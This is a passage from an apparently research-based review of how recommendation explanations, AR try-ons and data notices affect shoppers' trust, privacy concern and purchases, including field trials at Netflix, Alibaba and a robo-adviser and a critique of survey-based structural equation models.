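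To measure the face, the app needs a depth sensor or an object of known size, such as a bank card, which is 85.6 mm wide. If the shopper holds a card against their forehead and the card spans 321 pixels and the face 525, the face is 525 × 85.6 ÷ 321, or 140 mm, wide. The app can now recommend frames of about that width, but it also has a body measurement that it didn't need for the picture.

The phone can do all of this itself and then delete the images, or the app can send them to a server. The glasses look the same on the screen either way, so the shopper has to rely on a data notice to learn whether the images leave the phone.

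Some AR shopping apps use the camera to view products instead of people. *ARShopping* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype for physical shops that recognises groceries from their appearance and from printed markers on the price tags. The prototype looks up each product in a database and overlays a chart of features such as price, rating and nutrition. The 14 people who tried it rated its usefulness 5.78 out of 7 on average. Findings about privacy in one kind of AR may not apply to the other, because this kind needs pictures of shelves rather than faces.

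Face data from virtual try-ons has already led to legal disputes. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting scans of their face geometry. In *Svoboda v. Amazon.com*, shoppers allege that Amazon's virtual try-on collected such scans without meeting these requirements. In March 2024, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action. The ruling let the shoppers bring their claims together but did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law. The dispute concerns the tracking step, so it could arise even if a shop never used the scans to recommend anything.

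### A view, an explanation and a notice

AR can affect shoppers in three ways that studies often combine. With the glasses, they look like this:

| | What the shopper sees | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AR as a view | The frames on their own face | How the frames may look |
| An explanation inside AR | "Medium frames, because your face is about 140 mm wide", next to the frames | Why the app chose this size |
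| A data notice about AR | "We measure your face on your phone and delete the images when you close this page" | What happens to their data |

Seeing a product in AR can change what people want to buy, even without an explanation. *From tablet to table* reports two field studies and two laboratory experiments in which AR could increase people's desire for food and their likelihood of buying it, compared with a flat or three-dimensional picture. Seeing the food in their own surroundings made it feel more personally relevant to people and helped them imagine eating it. A shop that introduced AR and explanations together could easily mistake an effect of AR for an effect of the explanations.

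AR may also distract people from information elsewhere on the page. In experiments that compared it with video or 3D images, shoppers using AR looked up less information about things like materials and safety features, and they made worse choices. Shoppers might therefore not read an explanation placed below the camera view.

Researchers can also study parts of the AR view separately. *Shopping in augmented reality* (Smink, van Reijmersdal and colleagues) compared AR apps with non-AR apps and examined three possible reasons for any difference: how much the product seemed to be really there, how personal the app felt, and how intrusive it felt. *Try online before you buy* (Smink, Frowijn and colleagues, 2019) compared an AR try-on with a photo of the participant and a photo of a model. The participant's own photo is a useful comparison because it is personal but doesn't require live tracking.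 *Perceived value versus intrusiveness* (Xu and Ling) similarly compared a live "virtual mirror" with photo-based try-ons in a make-up app.

### Telling people what an AR shop collects

Sun, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, studied the AR view and the data notice in separate online experiments. In the first, people saw a shopping site with or without AR. They found the AR site more immersive and useful, which attracted them to it, but also more intrusive. In the second, everyone saw an AR site, but the sites differed in how openly they communicated about data. The more transparent site made people feel that their privacy was better protected, which made the site seem less intrusive.

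The first result fits the privacy calculus, since AR increased both the benefit and the drawback. The researchers used that theory, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Transparent Communication About Data Privacy Can Effectively Reduce the Feeling of Intrusiveness*. The second result can't be an effect of the AR view, because both groups had it. But the experiment can't show whether openness about data helps more in AR than elsewhere without a comparison on ordinary sites.

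Transparency had its effect mainly by making the site seem more transparent, and this indirect effect was stronger for people who had little trust in algorithms beforehand. In the Facebook study by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, acceptable explanations were associated with more interest in the advertiser mainly among people who already trusted Facebook. The two findings may be compatible, since a notice can reassure people who distrust algorithms, while an explanation of an ad may increase interest only if people already trust the company giving it.

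Openness about AR also had a better effect here than openness about AI did in the experiments by Poirier and colleagues, where it could put people off if they had no control over their data. One possible reason is that a try-on makes data collection obvious. Shoppers who switch on a camera may already have a privacy concern that the notice can address, whereas a notice about browsing history may make them aware of tracking they hadn't thought of.

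A data notice can make shoppers feel protected even when they aren't. A shop could publish the same reassuring notice and still keep every image, and shoppers couldn't tell from the try-on itself.

### Explanations on a shop shelf

Unlike a data notice, an explanation covers why an app recommends a product. Zimmermann, Mora and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations within AR in *Enhancing brick-and-mortar store shopping experience with an augmented reality shopping assistant application*. They designed a phone app that recognises a product on a shelf and displays recommendations, offers, product comparisons and a "buy" button around it. In August 2020, 252 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland evaluated the idea online from pictures and videos.

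Each participant saw three versions of a shopping trip in random order. One showed an ordinary shelf of products such as groceries, shoes or books. Another added AR recommendations and comparisons, and the third also explained them. The app design included five kinds of explanation:

- a statement that customers often bought the products together, or that the products were similar
- relevant features, such as a biscuit's nutritional table
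- a text box giving the reason
- highlighting of important features on the product itself
- a friend's comment, a social media comment or an overall rating

| Average rating, 1–5 | Ordinary shelf | AR | AR with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| Informativeness | 2.92 | 3.35 | 3.67 |
| Entertainment | 2.82 | 3.10 | 3.17 |
| Irritation | 2.23 | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Purchase intention | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.12 |
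| Trust in the app | not asked | 3.12 | 3.16 |

Adding explanations to the AR app made it seem more informative and slightly more useful. No other difference between the two AR versions was statistically significant. The data suggest an effect on trust between a fall of 0.03 points and a rise of 0.12, which rules out more than a small benefit. Yet when asked whether the explanations had helped, participants gave 191 positive answers and 38 negative ones.

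The trust questions covered whether the app seemed to work well, was reliable and gave the right information, but not what it did with people's data. The study didn't measure privacy concern either. These are notable gaps because the app was meant to draw on information such as purchase histories and social media. One participant objected to seeing what friends thought of a product, much like the fitness-plan users who disliked recommendations based on their friends' activity.

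The design can separate the effect of the explanations from that of AR, because two of the versions differed only in whether they explained the recommendations. It cannot show whether AR made the explanations work better or worse, since nobody saw them without AR, nor can it isolate the effect of AR, which was introduced together with the recommendations and comparisons. The study tested the five kinds of explanation together, and some of them, such as the nutritional table, give product information rather than a reason for the recommendation. That product information could account for much of the gain in informativeness.

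AR shops can also tell shoppers that other people or an AI approve of a product. Four scenario-based experiments on AR fashion shopping compared the two. Human approval increased purchase intention more, apparently because it made participants more confident in their decision. The difference was larger when they thought their privacy was well protected. "Other shoppers liked this on you" may persuade more people than "Our AI thinks this suits you", but it also implies that other shoppers have seen the shopper's picture.

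### Whether AR users expect to come back

Much of the research on AR shopping covers people's responses to the technology rather than their purchases. *Augmented Reality Marketing*, a review of the field, found that the most studied responses were attitudes towards the technology and the intention to use it again. *The Impact of Integrated AI and AR in E-Commerce* (2026), for example, surveyed 400 people in China who had used AR functions on Taobao, a large shopping platform, about personalised recommendations, immersion, usefulness, emotions, trust and whether they planned to keep using the platform.

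The researchers linked the answers in two chains, with each number giving the expected change in standard deviations when the previous answer rises by one:

- through usefulness: 0.323 × 0.273 × 0.307 = 0.027
- through immersion: 0.298 × 0.131 × 0.307 = 0.012

Together, the chains link a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived personalisation to a rise of only about 0.04 in the intention to keep using the platform. The overall correlation between the two was 0.284, so the chains don't account for most of the association. The link between personalisation and immersion was stronger among people who trusted the platform more, but this difference explained only an additional 1.8% of the variation in immersion.

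The survey recorded intentions at one moment and did not track whether anyone returned. It also excluded people who had never used Taobao's AR functions, including any who had avoided them because of the camera. It did not test explanations or data notices, so its results on trust can't show that either would bring people back.

### The same information in AR and elsewhere

People may be more inclined to believe a claim that comes with an AR image. In *Trust and attitude toward information presented using augmented reality*, Taub, Elmalech and Aharony (2024) asked 100 Israeli adults to judge whether 12 statements were true or false. All 12 were false, such as "Potato chips were invented in England". Each statement came as text or audio, with either a still image or an AR object that seemed to float in the participant's surroundings.

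Participants believed 54% of the trivia statements shown with AR and 49% of those shown with a still image. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it came mostly from the 33 people without a university education, who believed 56% and 43%. The participants came from the lead author's social network, and the study did not test shopping. Still, the result raises a concern about calibrated trust, because if AR makes false statements more believable, it could do the same for inaccurate explanations.

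Hoffmann, Joerß and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented reality-delivered product information at the point of sale*, compared AR with print in a working hypermarket. Over four weeks, they recruited shoppers at the entrance to view information on a cereal brand's environmental, social and regional record. The main analysis covered 250 people who pointed a tablet at the shelf and saw the information appear in front of the box. Another 153 read the same material in a booklet.

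The researchers randomly varied whether people saw only general statements or could also see supporting details, and whether they got all the information at once or chose what to open. The table shows how many tablet users said afterwards that they had bought the cereal.

| Share who bought the cereal | Statements only | Statements and details |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shown | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Shopper chose what to open | 9.8% | 1.6% |

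In AR, detailed information that people could choose among did worst. Hoffmann and colleagues found that people who chose what to open felt less fully informed, perhaps because they could tell they had skipped something. The booklet did not show this pattern. It sold less cereal than AR when people saw all the information, but much more when they could choose among detailed information. Closed AR panels give little idea of how much they contain, while a reader can feel how thick a booklet is even when reading only one page.

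These figures rest on very few purchases. Each version had an average of about 60 tablet users, so 1.6% is roughly one buyer. Only about a tenth of the shoppers approached agreed to take part, and they reported their own purchases, though the researchers checked samples of shopping carts. The AR and print groups may also have differed from the start, because the paper describes random assignment to the four versions within each medium but calls the booklet readers "additional" shoppers.

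The researchers also suggest that crowded shops make the problem worse. Among people who could see details, having to choose what to open lowered purchase intention by 0.64 points out of 5 at busy times and 0.33 at quiet times. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the two falls was small compared with the uncertainty in each.

In a follow-up at the same hypermarket, an AR app recommended beers to suit customers' preferences, and 55.3% of its users bought exactly the beer it recommended. The researchers took purchases from till data and compared 51 app users with 10,657 other beer buyers. The app users bought an average of 15.7 bottles of beer other than pilsner, about twice the other buyers' average of 7.9. They had volunteered after an invitation to find out more about beer, so they may already have been keener to try something new. Everyone with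 the app got recommendations, and the researchers did not assign users to see them with or without a reason.

The cereal results, like Nizette and colleagues' insurance experiment, give some grounds for showing an explanation automatically instead of making users press a button to see it. But the cereal messages described a product's record, not why an app had recommended it.

### How to test AR against text

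A direct test would keep the recommendation, wording and data the same and change only how people see them. The app would first measure every participant's face, so that "These frames suit a face about 140 mm wide" had the same basis in every group. It would then randomly assign each person to one of four pages. The numbers are invented trust ratings out of 7.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
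| Photo of the frames on a model | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Frames on the shopper's live image | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The explanation adds 0.3 points with the photo and 0.7 with the live image, so AR increases its effect by 0.4 points. A study with only the bottom row would find the full 0.7 but wouldn't show how much of it would have occurred without AR. A fifth group could see the live image with the explanation printed underneath instead of attached to the frames. This would separate the effect of seeing oneself from the effect of where the words appear. Showing a data notice to a random half of each group would also test the effect of the notice.

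Such a test would need many participants because it compares two differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 785 people in each of the four main groups, or 3,140 in total. They could use fewer if each person saw several versions, as in the study of the AR shopping assistant, but participants might then guess what the researchers were looking for.

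Participants should also be able to buy the glasses with their own money and return them. For example, if AR makes a poor explanation more convincing, sales might rise at first and returns might rise later.

Researchers should also record who refuses to turn on the camera, because a test that includes only people who agree would leave out those with the strongest privacy worries. *Willingness to grant access to personal information* reports four experiments on data sharing in AR apps and examines the gap between how people expect to react to a request and what they do when they face one. Some participants should see the data notice before the app asks to use the camera, so that researchers can see whether the notice changes how many refuse.

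## Experiments with real customers on live platforms

A field experiment can show whether an explanation changes what people do when they are spending their own money, time or loyalty points. It also includes customers who scroll past the message. But a company's records show clicks and orders, not feelings. Someone may buy a rain jacket through an explained recommendation and still resent how much the shop knew about them. Researchers could send customers a questionnaire, but only some would answer. None of the main trials below measured trust or privacy concern among the customers it tested.

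### A longer title on two reward sites

Kim and colleagues followed their online experiments on ad explanations with two field experiments. They worked with a company that runs online shops for loyalty programmes, where hotel guests, for example, can spend their points. As customers browse, a sidebar suggests items based on their behaviour. Kim and colleagues call these suggestions targeted ads, though they are closer to ordinary shop recommendations. For two weeks in spring 2017, the company randomly varied the sidebar's title.

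On the first site, which 9,079 customers used during the test, the title was either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". On the second, which had 1,862 customers, the longer title was "Recommended based on what you've shared with us". Both longer titles disclosed uses of data that people in the earlier studies had mostly tolerated.

| Average | "Recommended" | Title with a reason | Relative change |
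|---|---|---|---|
| First site: clicks on suggested items | 0.09 | 0.10 | +11% |
| First site: seconds on their pages | 6.35 | 8.52 | +34% |
| First site: spending on them | 0.16 | 0.22 | +38% |
| Second site: clicks on suggested items | 0.08 | 0.12 | +50% |
| Second site: seconds on their pages | 5.98 | 8.31 | +39% |
| Second site: spending on them | 0.17 | 0.11 | −35% |

The relative changes in clicks are rough because the paper rounds the averages to two decimal places. The increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24% on the first site and from 35% to 67% on the second. The fall in spending on the second site was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Clicks were the main outcome in both experiments, and Kim and colleagues treated time and spending as exploratory.

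The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. On the first site, the tests for time and spending count 279,006 records, or about 31 for each customer. But the company assigned customers to a title, not records. A keen shopper's 31 records will all tend to show a keen shopper, so they carry less information than single records from 31 different people. The usual correction is the *design effect*:

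design effect = 1 + (records per person − 1) × correlation between one person's records

With 31 records per person and a within-person correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 30 × 0.1, or 4. The 279,006 records would then carry only about as much information as 70,000 independent ones.

Kim and colleagues say their model included each participant's ID to allow for differences between people. But the published tests count records, and the margins of error for clicks are about as small as they would be if every record came from a different person. The next table shows how the p-values would change if the tests had made no allowance for repeated records. It assumes that everyone on a site had the same number of records. If a few customers browsed far more than the rest, the p-values would be higher.

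| Correlation between one person's records | First site, clicks | First site, spending | Second site, clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | below 0.001 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.30 | below 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.002 |

The longer titles probably did attract more clicks, because that increase holds even if the correlation is strong. The increase in spending does not hold even if the correlation is very weak. The standard deviation of spending was also roughly 40 times the average, so a few large orders could have produced the difference. Since spending fell on the second site, the two experiments give no good evidence that the explanations increased sales.

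It is also unclear why clicks rose. In the online bookshop experiment, a similar message about same-site browsing had not increased interest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the reward sites did better because members trust them. To support this, they asked 164 other people to rate a company they had bought from. Those who belonged to the company's loyalty programme trusted it more (5.99 out of 7) than those who had not joined it (5.34). That comparison gives little evidence about the two sites in the experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

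As in the restaurant experiment, some of the increase may have come from customers learning that the items were chosen for them, which they couldn't tell from "Recommended" alone. A third group shown the title "Recommended for you" would have helped to separate this effect from that of learning where the data came from.

### Other readers or similar articles

The experiments on reward sites compared an explanation with a bare label. In *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings*, Gai and Klesse (2019) compared two explanations that could describe the same recommendation. They worked with a media company that sends articles about social science research to its subscribers on WeChat, a Chinese app. Every weekday for 31 days in 2017, the company ended its main article with links to two older articles. One link used the user-based wording "People who like this article also like…",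 and the other used the item-based wording "More analyses of scientific research". The researchers had randomly assigned the 62 older articles to the two wordings.

Of the people who read the main article, 0.72% clicked on the user-based link and 0.51% on the item-based one. The relative difference is 41%, but for a typical audience of about 3,000 readers that means 22 clicks instead of 16. Fourteen months later, a second study used new articles and changed the item-based wording to "Similar to this article". The rates were 1.25% and 1.06%, a relative difference of 18%.

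The second result depends heavily on how the researchers analysed the data.

| Articles included | User-based | Item-based | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, without one unusually popular article | 0.72% | 0.51% | below 0.001 |
| First study, all articles | 1.26% | 0.56% | 0.002 |
| Second study, without one unusually popular article, adjusted for publication year | 1.25% | 1.06% | 0.015 |
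| Second study, the same articles, unadjusted | 1.01% | 0.88% | 0.075 |
| Second study, all articles | 0.32 points lower than item-based | – | 0.26 |

These studies also treat repeated measurements as separate observations. The first has 228 observations but only 61 articles, because the researchers recorded each article's readership after one, two and three days and after two weeks. The counts are cumulative and barely changed after the first day. Articles with user-based wording averaged 343 reads after one day and 349 after two weeks. Treating the four counts as exact copies of each other would raise the first study's p-value to about 0.05 and the second's to about 0.2. The first study therefore offers some support for user-based wording, and the second adds little.

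Gai and Klesse think that user-based wording works because it gives readers an extra reason to expect to like something. In a survey of 780 subscribers, both wordings suggested equally strongly that the articles were similar, but the user-based wording made people slightly more likely to think that the recommendation matched their tastes with those of other readers (4.38 against 4.18 out of 6).

This extra reason helps only if people believe the other readers share their tastes. Gai and Klesse tested that condition in online experiments, so the limits below come from paid participants, not the WeChat subscribers.

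- **Experience.** In an online museum, 403 people could click to see a painting related to one they liked. Among those who never visited art museums, the click rate was 7.8 percentage points higher with user-based wording. Among those who visited often or very often, the wording made no detectable difference. In a later experiment with books, people who often visited bookshops clicked less on user-based recommendations than on item-based ones.
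- **Visible differences.** In the same book experiment, some participants could see that nearly everyone who liked a book was of the other gender. User-based wording then lowered the click rate by 6.6 points compared with item-based wording. In another experiment, adults aged 25 or over were less inclined to click when they learned that the other customers were aged 18 to 24.
- **An unappealing starting point.** User-based wording had no advantage when people were not much attracted to the book they were already looking at. Learning that others liked that book too tells them little about their own tastes.

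A shop selling rain jackets might therefore use "People like you bought this" for a first-time hiker and "Similar to the jacket you viewed" for an experienced one. Gai and Klesse expect the difference to be smaller for products that people judge more on quality than on taste, such as laptops, and rain jackets are partly that kind of product. The field studies used free articles, so they can't show how large the difference would be for jackets. They also don't show that either wording works better than no explanation.

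### Explanations written by AI

Companies have begun to test AI-written explanations on customers, but it is often hard to tell what caused the results. *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (2026) reports an eight-week test in July and August 2025. Customers who saw a recommendation with an AI-written reason clicked 1.48 times as often as those who saw items picked by people, and 1.61 times as often as those who saw items picked by older software. Neither comparison group saw explanations, but the new system also chose different items, and in offline tests it chose better when it wrote out a reason first. The higher click rate may therefore be due much more to the choice of items than to the explanations.

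*CARTS* (2025) reports a test in an online shop where AI wrote titles for groups of recommended products. Compared with an existing explanation system, the new titles increased clicks by 0.8% and additions to the shopping basket by 6.28%. All customers in the test saw some kind of title, so the result shows only that one wording did better than another. The titles also read more like advertising than reasons for a recommendation, such as "Sleek and high-performance MacBook Pro and Air".

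Netflix ran a cleaner comparison. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a five-week test on tens of millions of members who used its mobile app. Some saw AI-written explanations and others saw none. The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, far too many for people to read, so Netflix used other AI models to check them:

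1. A language model writes a sentence that links a recommended title to another title, for example by calling a holiday romance "much like *My Secret Santa*".
2. AI judges compare the sentence with information about both titles. There is one judge for each of three essential criteria, and each gives a pass or a fail with a reason.
3. If the sentence fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again, up to three times.
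4. The system discards a sentence that still fails. More than 75% eventually pass.
5. Another model chooses which approved sentence best suits each member, so many people may see the same one.

Netflix considers showing a bad explanation a threat to members' trust, but discarding a good one only a lost opportunity. When tuning the judges, it therefore gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones.

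Netflix also had people check the judges. It started with about 900 human-labelled explanations, and each week at least three raters reviewed each of about 300 more. Netflix compared the judges' decisions with the raters' majority view. A judge would need retraining if it scored more than two standard deviations below the average individual rater, but this didn't happen during the test. The reviewers still found weaknesses that the scores didn't show, such as explanations that compared stand-up comedy shows with the same descriptive labels but very different cultural contexts.

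These checks can show that an explanation describes two titles accurately, but not that it gives the real reason for the recommendation, because the judges receive information about the titles and not the recommender's calculations.

The explanations led to a 0.2% increase in viewing of titles that members had not watched before, and a 0.3% increase in sessions in which members found something to play, or about three more for every 1,000 such sessions. Both increases were statistically significant. Kong and colleagues reported only the measures they considered most relevant to discovery, so other measures may have stayed the same or fallen. They note that no member complaints about the explanations reached the company's escalation process, but people can distrust an explanation without complaining.

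An average this small could reflect a larger effect on a few people. If only one member in 20 read the explanations and the others behaved as usual, an average increase of 0.3% would mean an increase of about 6% among those who read them. The published results can't show whether this happened.

Netflix's percentages shouldn't be applied to online shopping. Members have already paid for their subscription and can abandon a film after ten minutes, so an explanation doesn't have to persuade them to spend more money. The checking procedure would carry over more easily, and it would matter more in a shop, where a false claim that a jacket is waterproof could cost the buyer money.

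Shops may also struggle to measure effects of this size. If 3% of visitors buy something, a shop would need about 56 million visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3% relative increase in buyers. For a 5% increase, it would need about 200,000 in each group. A medium-sized shop that finds "no significant effect" may have too few visitors to detect a small one.

### When the recommendation concerns savings

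Explanations did not measurably help in a trial where customers had more at stake. For *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) worked with a French robo-adviser, a service that uses software to recommend investments. New clients filled in a questionnaire about their finances and received a recommended risk score, from 2 (a portfolio mostly in a fund that protects the client's capital) to 10 (a portfolio entirely in shares). They could accept that score or choose another.

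The service randomly showed some clients a bar chart beside their recommended score. The chart described the typical client with that score, including how long they planned to invest, how likely they were to withdraw money and how they felt about risk. It accurately reflected the software's scoring rules. Over 105 days, 3,856 people signed 4,645 contracts. Clients accepted the recommended score in 55.26% of contracts with the chart and 54.63% of those without it (p = 0.67).

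The chart's effect on acceptance was probably somewhere between a fall of about 2 percentage points and a rise of 3.5. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could not have detected one as small as Netflix's. The chart also made no detectable difference to how often clients looked at other scores or how far they moved from the recommended one. Unlike the analyses of the reward sites and WeChat articles, the main analysis here adjusted its margins of error for people who appeared more than once.

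Many clients seem to have known what they wanted before they saw the recommendation. Among those who received a score of 8 and chose a different one, nearly three quarters chose 10. The chart may also have been too general to persuade anyone, since it showed only the average client with that score. Showing how each client's own answers had led to the score might have worked better.

Boulu-Reshef and colleagues could analyse only signed contracts, because the company did not let them disclose how many people had started the process. If the chart had reassured some people enough to sign, or put others off, the acceptance rates would not show it. The two groups signed similar numbers of contracts (2,291 with the chart and 2,354 without), so there is no sign of a large effect on signing.

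Device and experience were more closely linked to acceptance than the chart was. The odds of accepting the recommendation were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer, and about 39% higher for first-time users than for returning ones. Clients chose their own devices, so the difference between devices may reflect who signs up on a phone.

This trial's results may differ from the others because an explanation can more easily get people to look at something than change a decision they care about. Clicking on a link or starting a film has little consequence, while choosing a portfolio may affect someone's savings for years. The results from the first reward site fit this idea, since clicks clearly rose there and sales may not have. But the trials also differed in country, product and type of explanation, so testing the idea would require using the same explanation for both low-stakes and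 high-stakes choices.

### What a shop could lose if people withdraw their data

An explanation could also lead shoppers to turn off personalised recommendations. None of the trials above reports whether anyone did. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes an experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform, which indicates what might be lost if shoppers did this. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same experiment in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* to study how people shopped when their recommendations got worse.

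On an ordinary day in summer 2019, Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for a random group of customers. These customers mostly saw popular products instead. Search worked as usual.

| Homepage recommendations | With personal data | Without personal data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of displayed products that customers clicked | 4.5% | 1.1% | −75% |
| Sales per customer | 1.363 | 0.257 | −81% |

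According to the business school CKGSB (2024), the number of different products on the homepage also fell, from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90% of the places. Sales fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading ones. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people from smaller cities and towns.

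The 81% fall covers only sales through the homepage recommendations. Many people searched for products instead, and their searches became longer and more specific. Yuan and colleagues calculate that extra sales through search made up for 52.8% of the loss, and they report that purchases through search rose by 6.4%. If the 6.4% refers to the value of sales, search already accounted for far more sales than the recommendations did, and combined sales through the two channels fell by only about 5%. That is still a lot of money for a platform of Alibaba's size.

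These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an explanation would have to raise sales to make up for the customers it leads to withdraw their data. If 2% of customers withdrew and then behaved like those in the experiment, the shop would lose 1.6% (2% × 81%) of its sales through homepage recommendations. To break even on that channel, it would have to sell about 1.7% more to the remaining 98% of customers. If 10% withdrew, it would have to sell 9% more to the rest. Because some sales would move to search, the loss across the whole shop would be smaller, at about 0.1% of sales in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

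The real loss could be smaller than in the Alibaba test, because customers there did not choose to go without personalisation, and people who do opt out may be those who used the recommendations least. The loss could also be larger, because recommendations for each customer depend partly on data from others. If many people opted out, recommendations could get worse for those who stayed, and a one-day test on a small share of customers can't show this effect.

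Some customers may have avoided purchases they would have regretted, so lower sales don't prove that customers were worse off. But the extra searching suggests that many missed recommendations they had found useful. Either way, the experiment shows why a shop might prefer an explanation that doesn't draw attention to the off switch.

### Tests that companies keep to themselves

Large platforms run experiments all the time but publish few tests of explanations. If they mainly publish successes, this *publication bias* will make explanations seem more effective than they are, even if every published number is correct.

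For example, suppose an explanation raises sales by 1%, and 100 companies each test it with a standard error of 2 percentage points. About seven of them will, by chance, measure an increase above 3.9%, the threshold for statistical significance. If only those seven publish, readers will see seven reports of a significant increase and none to the contrary, with an average increase of about 4.8%, nearly five times the true one.

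Companies have plausible reasons not to publish their tests. A rival could easily copy the wording of a successful explanation, and a failed test is of little use for publicity. If an honest explanation reduced sales and the company dropped it, a regulator could ask awkward questions about why. Publishing also reveals how a platform collects and uses data. These reasons are guesses, because the published trials can't show why other tests went unpublished.

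The trials show how much control companies have over what outsiders learn. The French robo-adviser required a non-disclosure agreement before it would share data, and the researchers could not reveal its name or the exact dates of the test. They also did not register their plans in advance, partly because of the company's confidentiality rules and timetable. However, the company had no right to block publication, which may be one reason a trial that found no benefit became public. Netflix employees wrote the account of the company's test, chose which results to include and kept the criteria for a good explanation confidential.

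There are too few trials to estimate how many went unpublished. Companies could make the record more reliable by registering a test before it starts, naming the main outcome and agreeing to publish whatever they find. They could also release results for each customer instead of each click, so that others could check the p-values.

Another gap in the evidence exists because companies choose which messages to test. Messages on the reward sites referred to customers' clicks on the same site and to details they had shared themselves. The WeChat links mentioned other readers or similar articles, and Netflix mentioned films. None of these messages disclosed that a company had bought customers' data, inferred something about them or tracked them from another website. Online experiments suggest that such messages would hurt sales the most, so companies have little reason to try them on people who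 are about to buy.

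## Surveys of shoppers and what their statistics can show

Sales records don't show whether a customer trusted the shop, so researchers often ask shoppers directly. In a typical survey, a few hundred shoppers rate a shop's transparency, their trust in it, their privacy concern and their purchase intention in one questionnaire. The researchers don't randomly assign shoppers to see an explanation or go without one. They then fit a *structural equation model*, a set of equations that states which ratings they think influence which others, to estimate how strong each link is.

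### A model with three ratings

Suppose 500 shoppers rate how transparent an outdoor shop is, how much they trust it and how likely they are to buy a jacket there. In this invented example, the correlation is 0.5 between transparency and trust, 0.6 between trust and purchase intention, and 0.3 between transparency and purchase intention. The researchers propose that transparency builds trust and that trust leads people to buy.

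Each arrow in the model has a *path coefficient*, which is how many standard deviations the second rating differs by when the first differs by one standard deviation and the model's other influences on the second stay the same. Here the coefficient is 0.5 from transparency to trust and 0.6 from trust to purchase intention. A shopper who rates transparency one standard deviation above average should therefore be 0.5 standard deviations above average on trust and 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, above average on purchase intention. This product is the *indirect effect* of transparency on purchase intention.

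A model *fits* well if the correlations it implies are close to those in the data. This model and two quite different ones all imply a correlation of 0.3 between transparency and purchase intention, exactly as in the survey, so all three fit perfectly.

| Proposed account | Arrows | Implied correlation between transparency and purchase intention |
|---|---|---|
| Openness builds trust, and trust leads people to buy | transparency → trust → intention | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
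| People who want the jacket talk themselves into trusting the shop, then assume it is open | intention → trust → transparency | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Years of good service built trust, which improves both other ratings | transparency ← trust → intention | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

Researchers can rule out some models by checking how well they fit the data. For example, if transparency and purchase intention each influenced trust but were otherwise unrelated, the correlation between them would be zero, but in the survey it is not. Measures of fit can't distinguish between the three accounts in the table, so the researchers have to choose on other grounds, such as an experiment or knowledge of what came first.

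### Trust and worry about a shopping assistant

In *When Trust and Privacy Pull in Opposite Directions* (Zhuo, Zhu and Liu, 2026), 588 participants in China asked Taobao's AI shopping assistant for products inspired by the country's cultural heritage, then rated the assistant.

People who trusted the assistant more were more inclined to buy (a path of 0.336), as were people who found it more useful (0.322). After controlling for the other ratings, people with more privacy concern were less inclined to buy (−0.350). Shoppers who found the recommendations more personal reported more trust (0.303) but also far more privacy concern (0.730). Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an indirect link between personalisation and purchase intention of +0.10 through trust, +0.07 through usefulness and −0.26 through privacy concern. A direct link of 0.32 made the total positive, at 0.24.

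Shoppers who felt they understood why the assistant recommended something found it more useful and trusted it slightly more. This sense of understanding had an indirect association of 0.118 with purchase intention through usefulness and trust combined. Its direct association was −0.096, so the total was only about 0.02. The direct association wasn't statistically significant, and if it is really zero, the total is closer to 0.12, which is still small.

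The result for privacy concern depends heavily on what else is in the model.

| Ratings held constant | Link between privacy concern and purchase intention |
|---|---|
| None | +0.236 |
| Usefulness | +0.030 |
| Usefulness and trust | −0.107 |
| Usefulness, trust and personalisation | −0.308 |
| Full model | −0.350 |

Before any adjustment, shoppers who worried more about their data were also more inclined to buy. Personalisation may explain much of this, since closely matched suggestions could make people both keener on the products and more worried about their data. If so, it makes sense to compare shoppers who gave personalisation similar ratings. Holding trust constant is harder to justify. If worry lowers trust, and lower trust reduces buying, then adjusting for trust hides part of the reduction in buying that worry causes.

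Zhuo and colleagues also tried other arrangements of the arrows. Adding one from usefulness to trust left the fit practically unchanged, at 0.980 on an index where 1 is best. A version in which the assistant's features affected trust only through usefulness fitted significantly worse, but it still scored 0.969, above the 0.95 that researchers commonly treat as a good fit. A model can therefore pass the usual test even when another model fits the same data significantly better.

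The link between people's opinions of the assistant and their intention to buy depended on their AI literacy. Participants assessed their own literacy by rating their ability to use AI, spot its errors and recognise issues such as commercial influence. The table shows how much purchase intention differed, on a 7-point scale, for each extra point of trust or privacy concern.

| Self-rated AI literacy | Trust | Privacy concern |
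|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Average | +0.26 | −0.22 |
| High | +0.42 | −0.39 |

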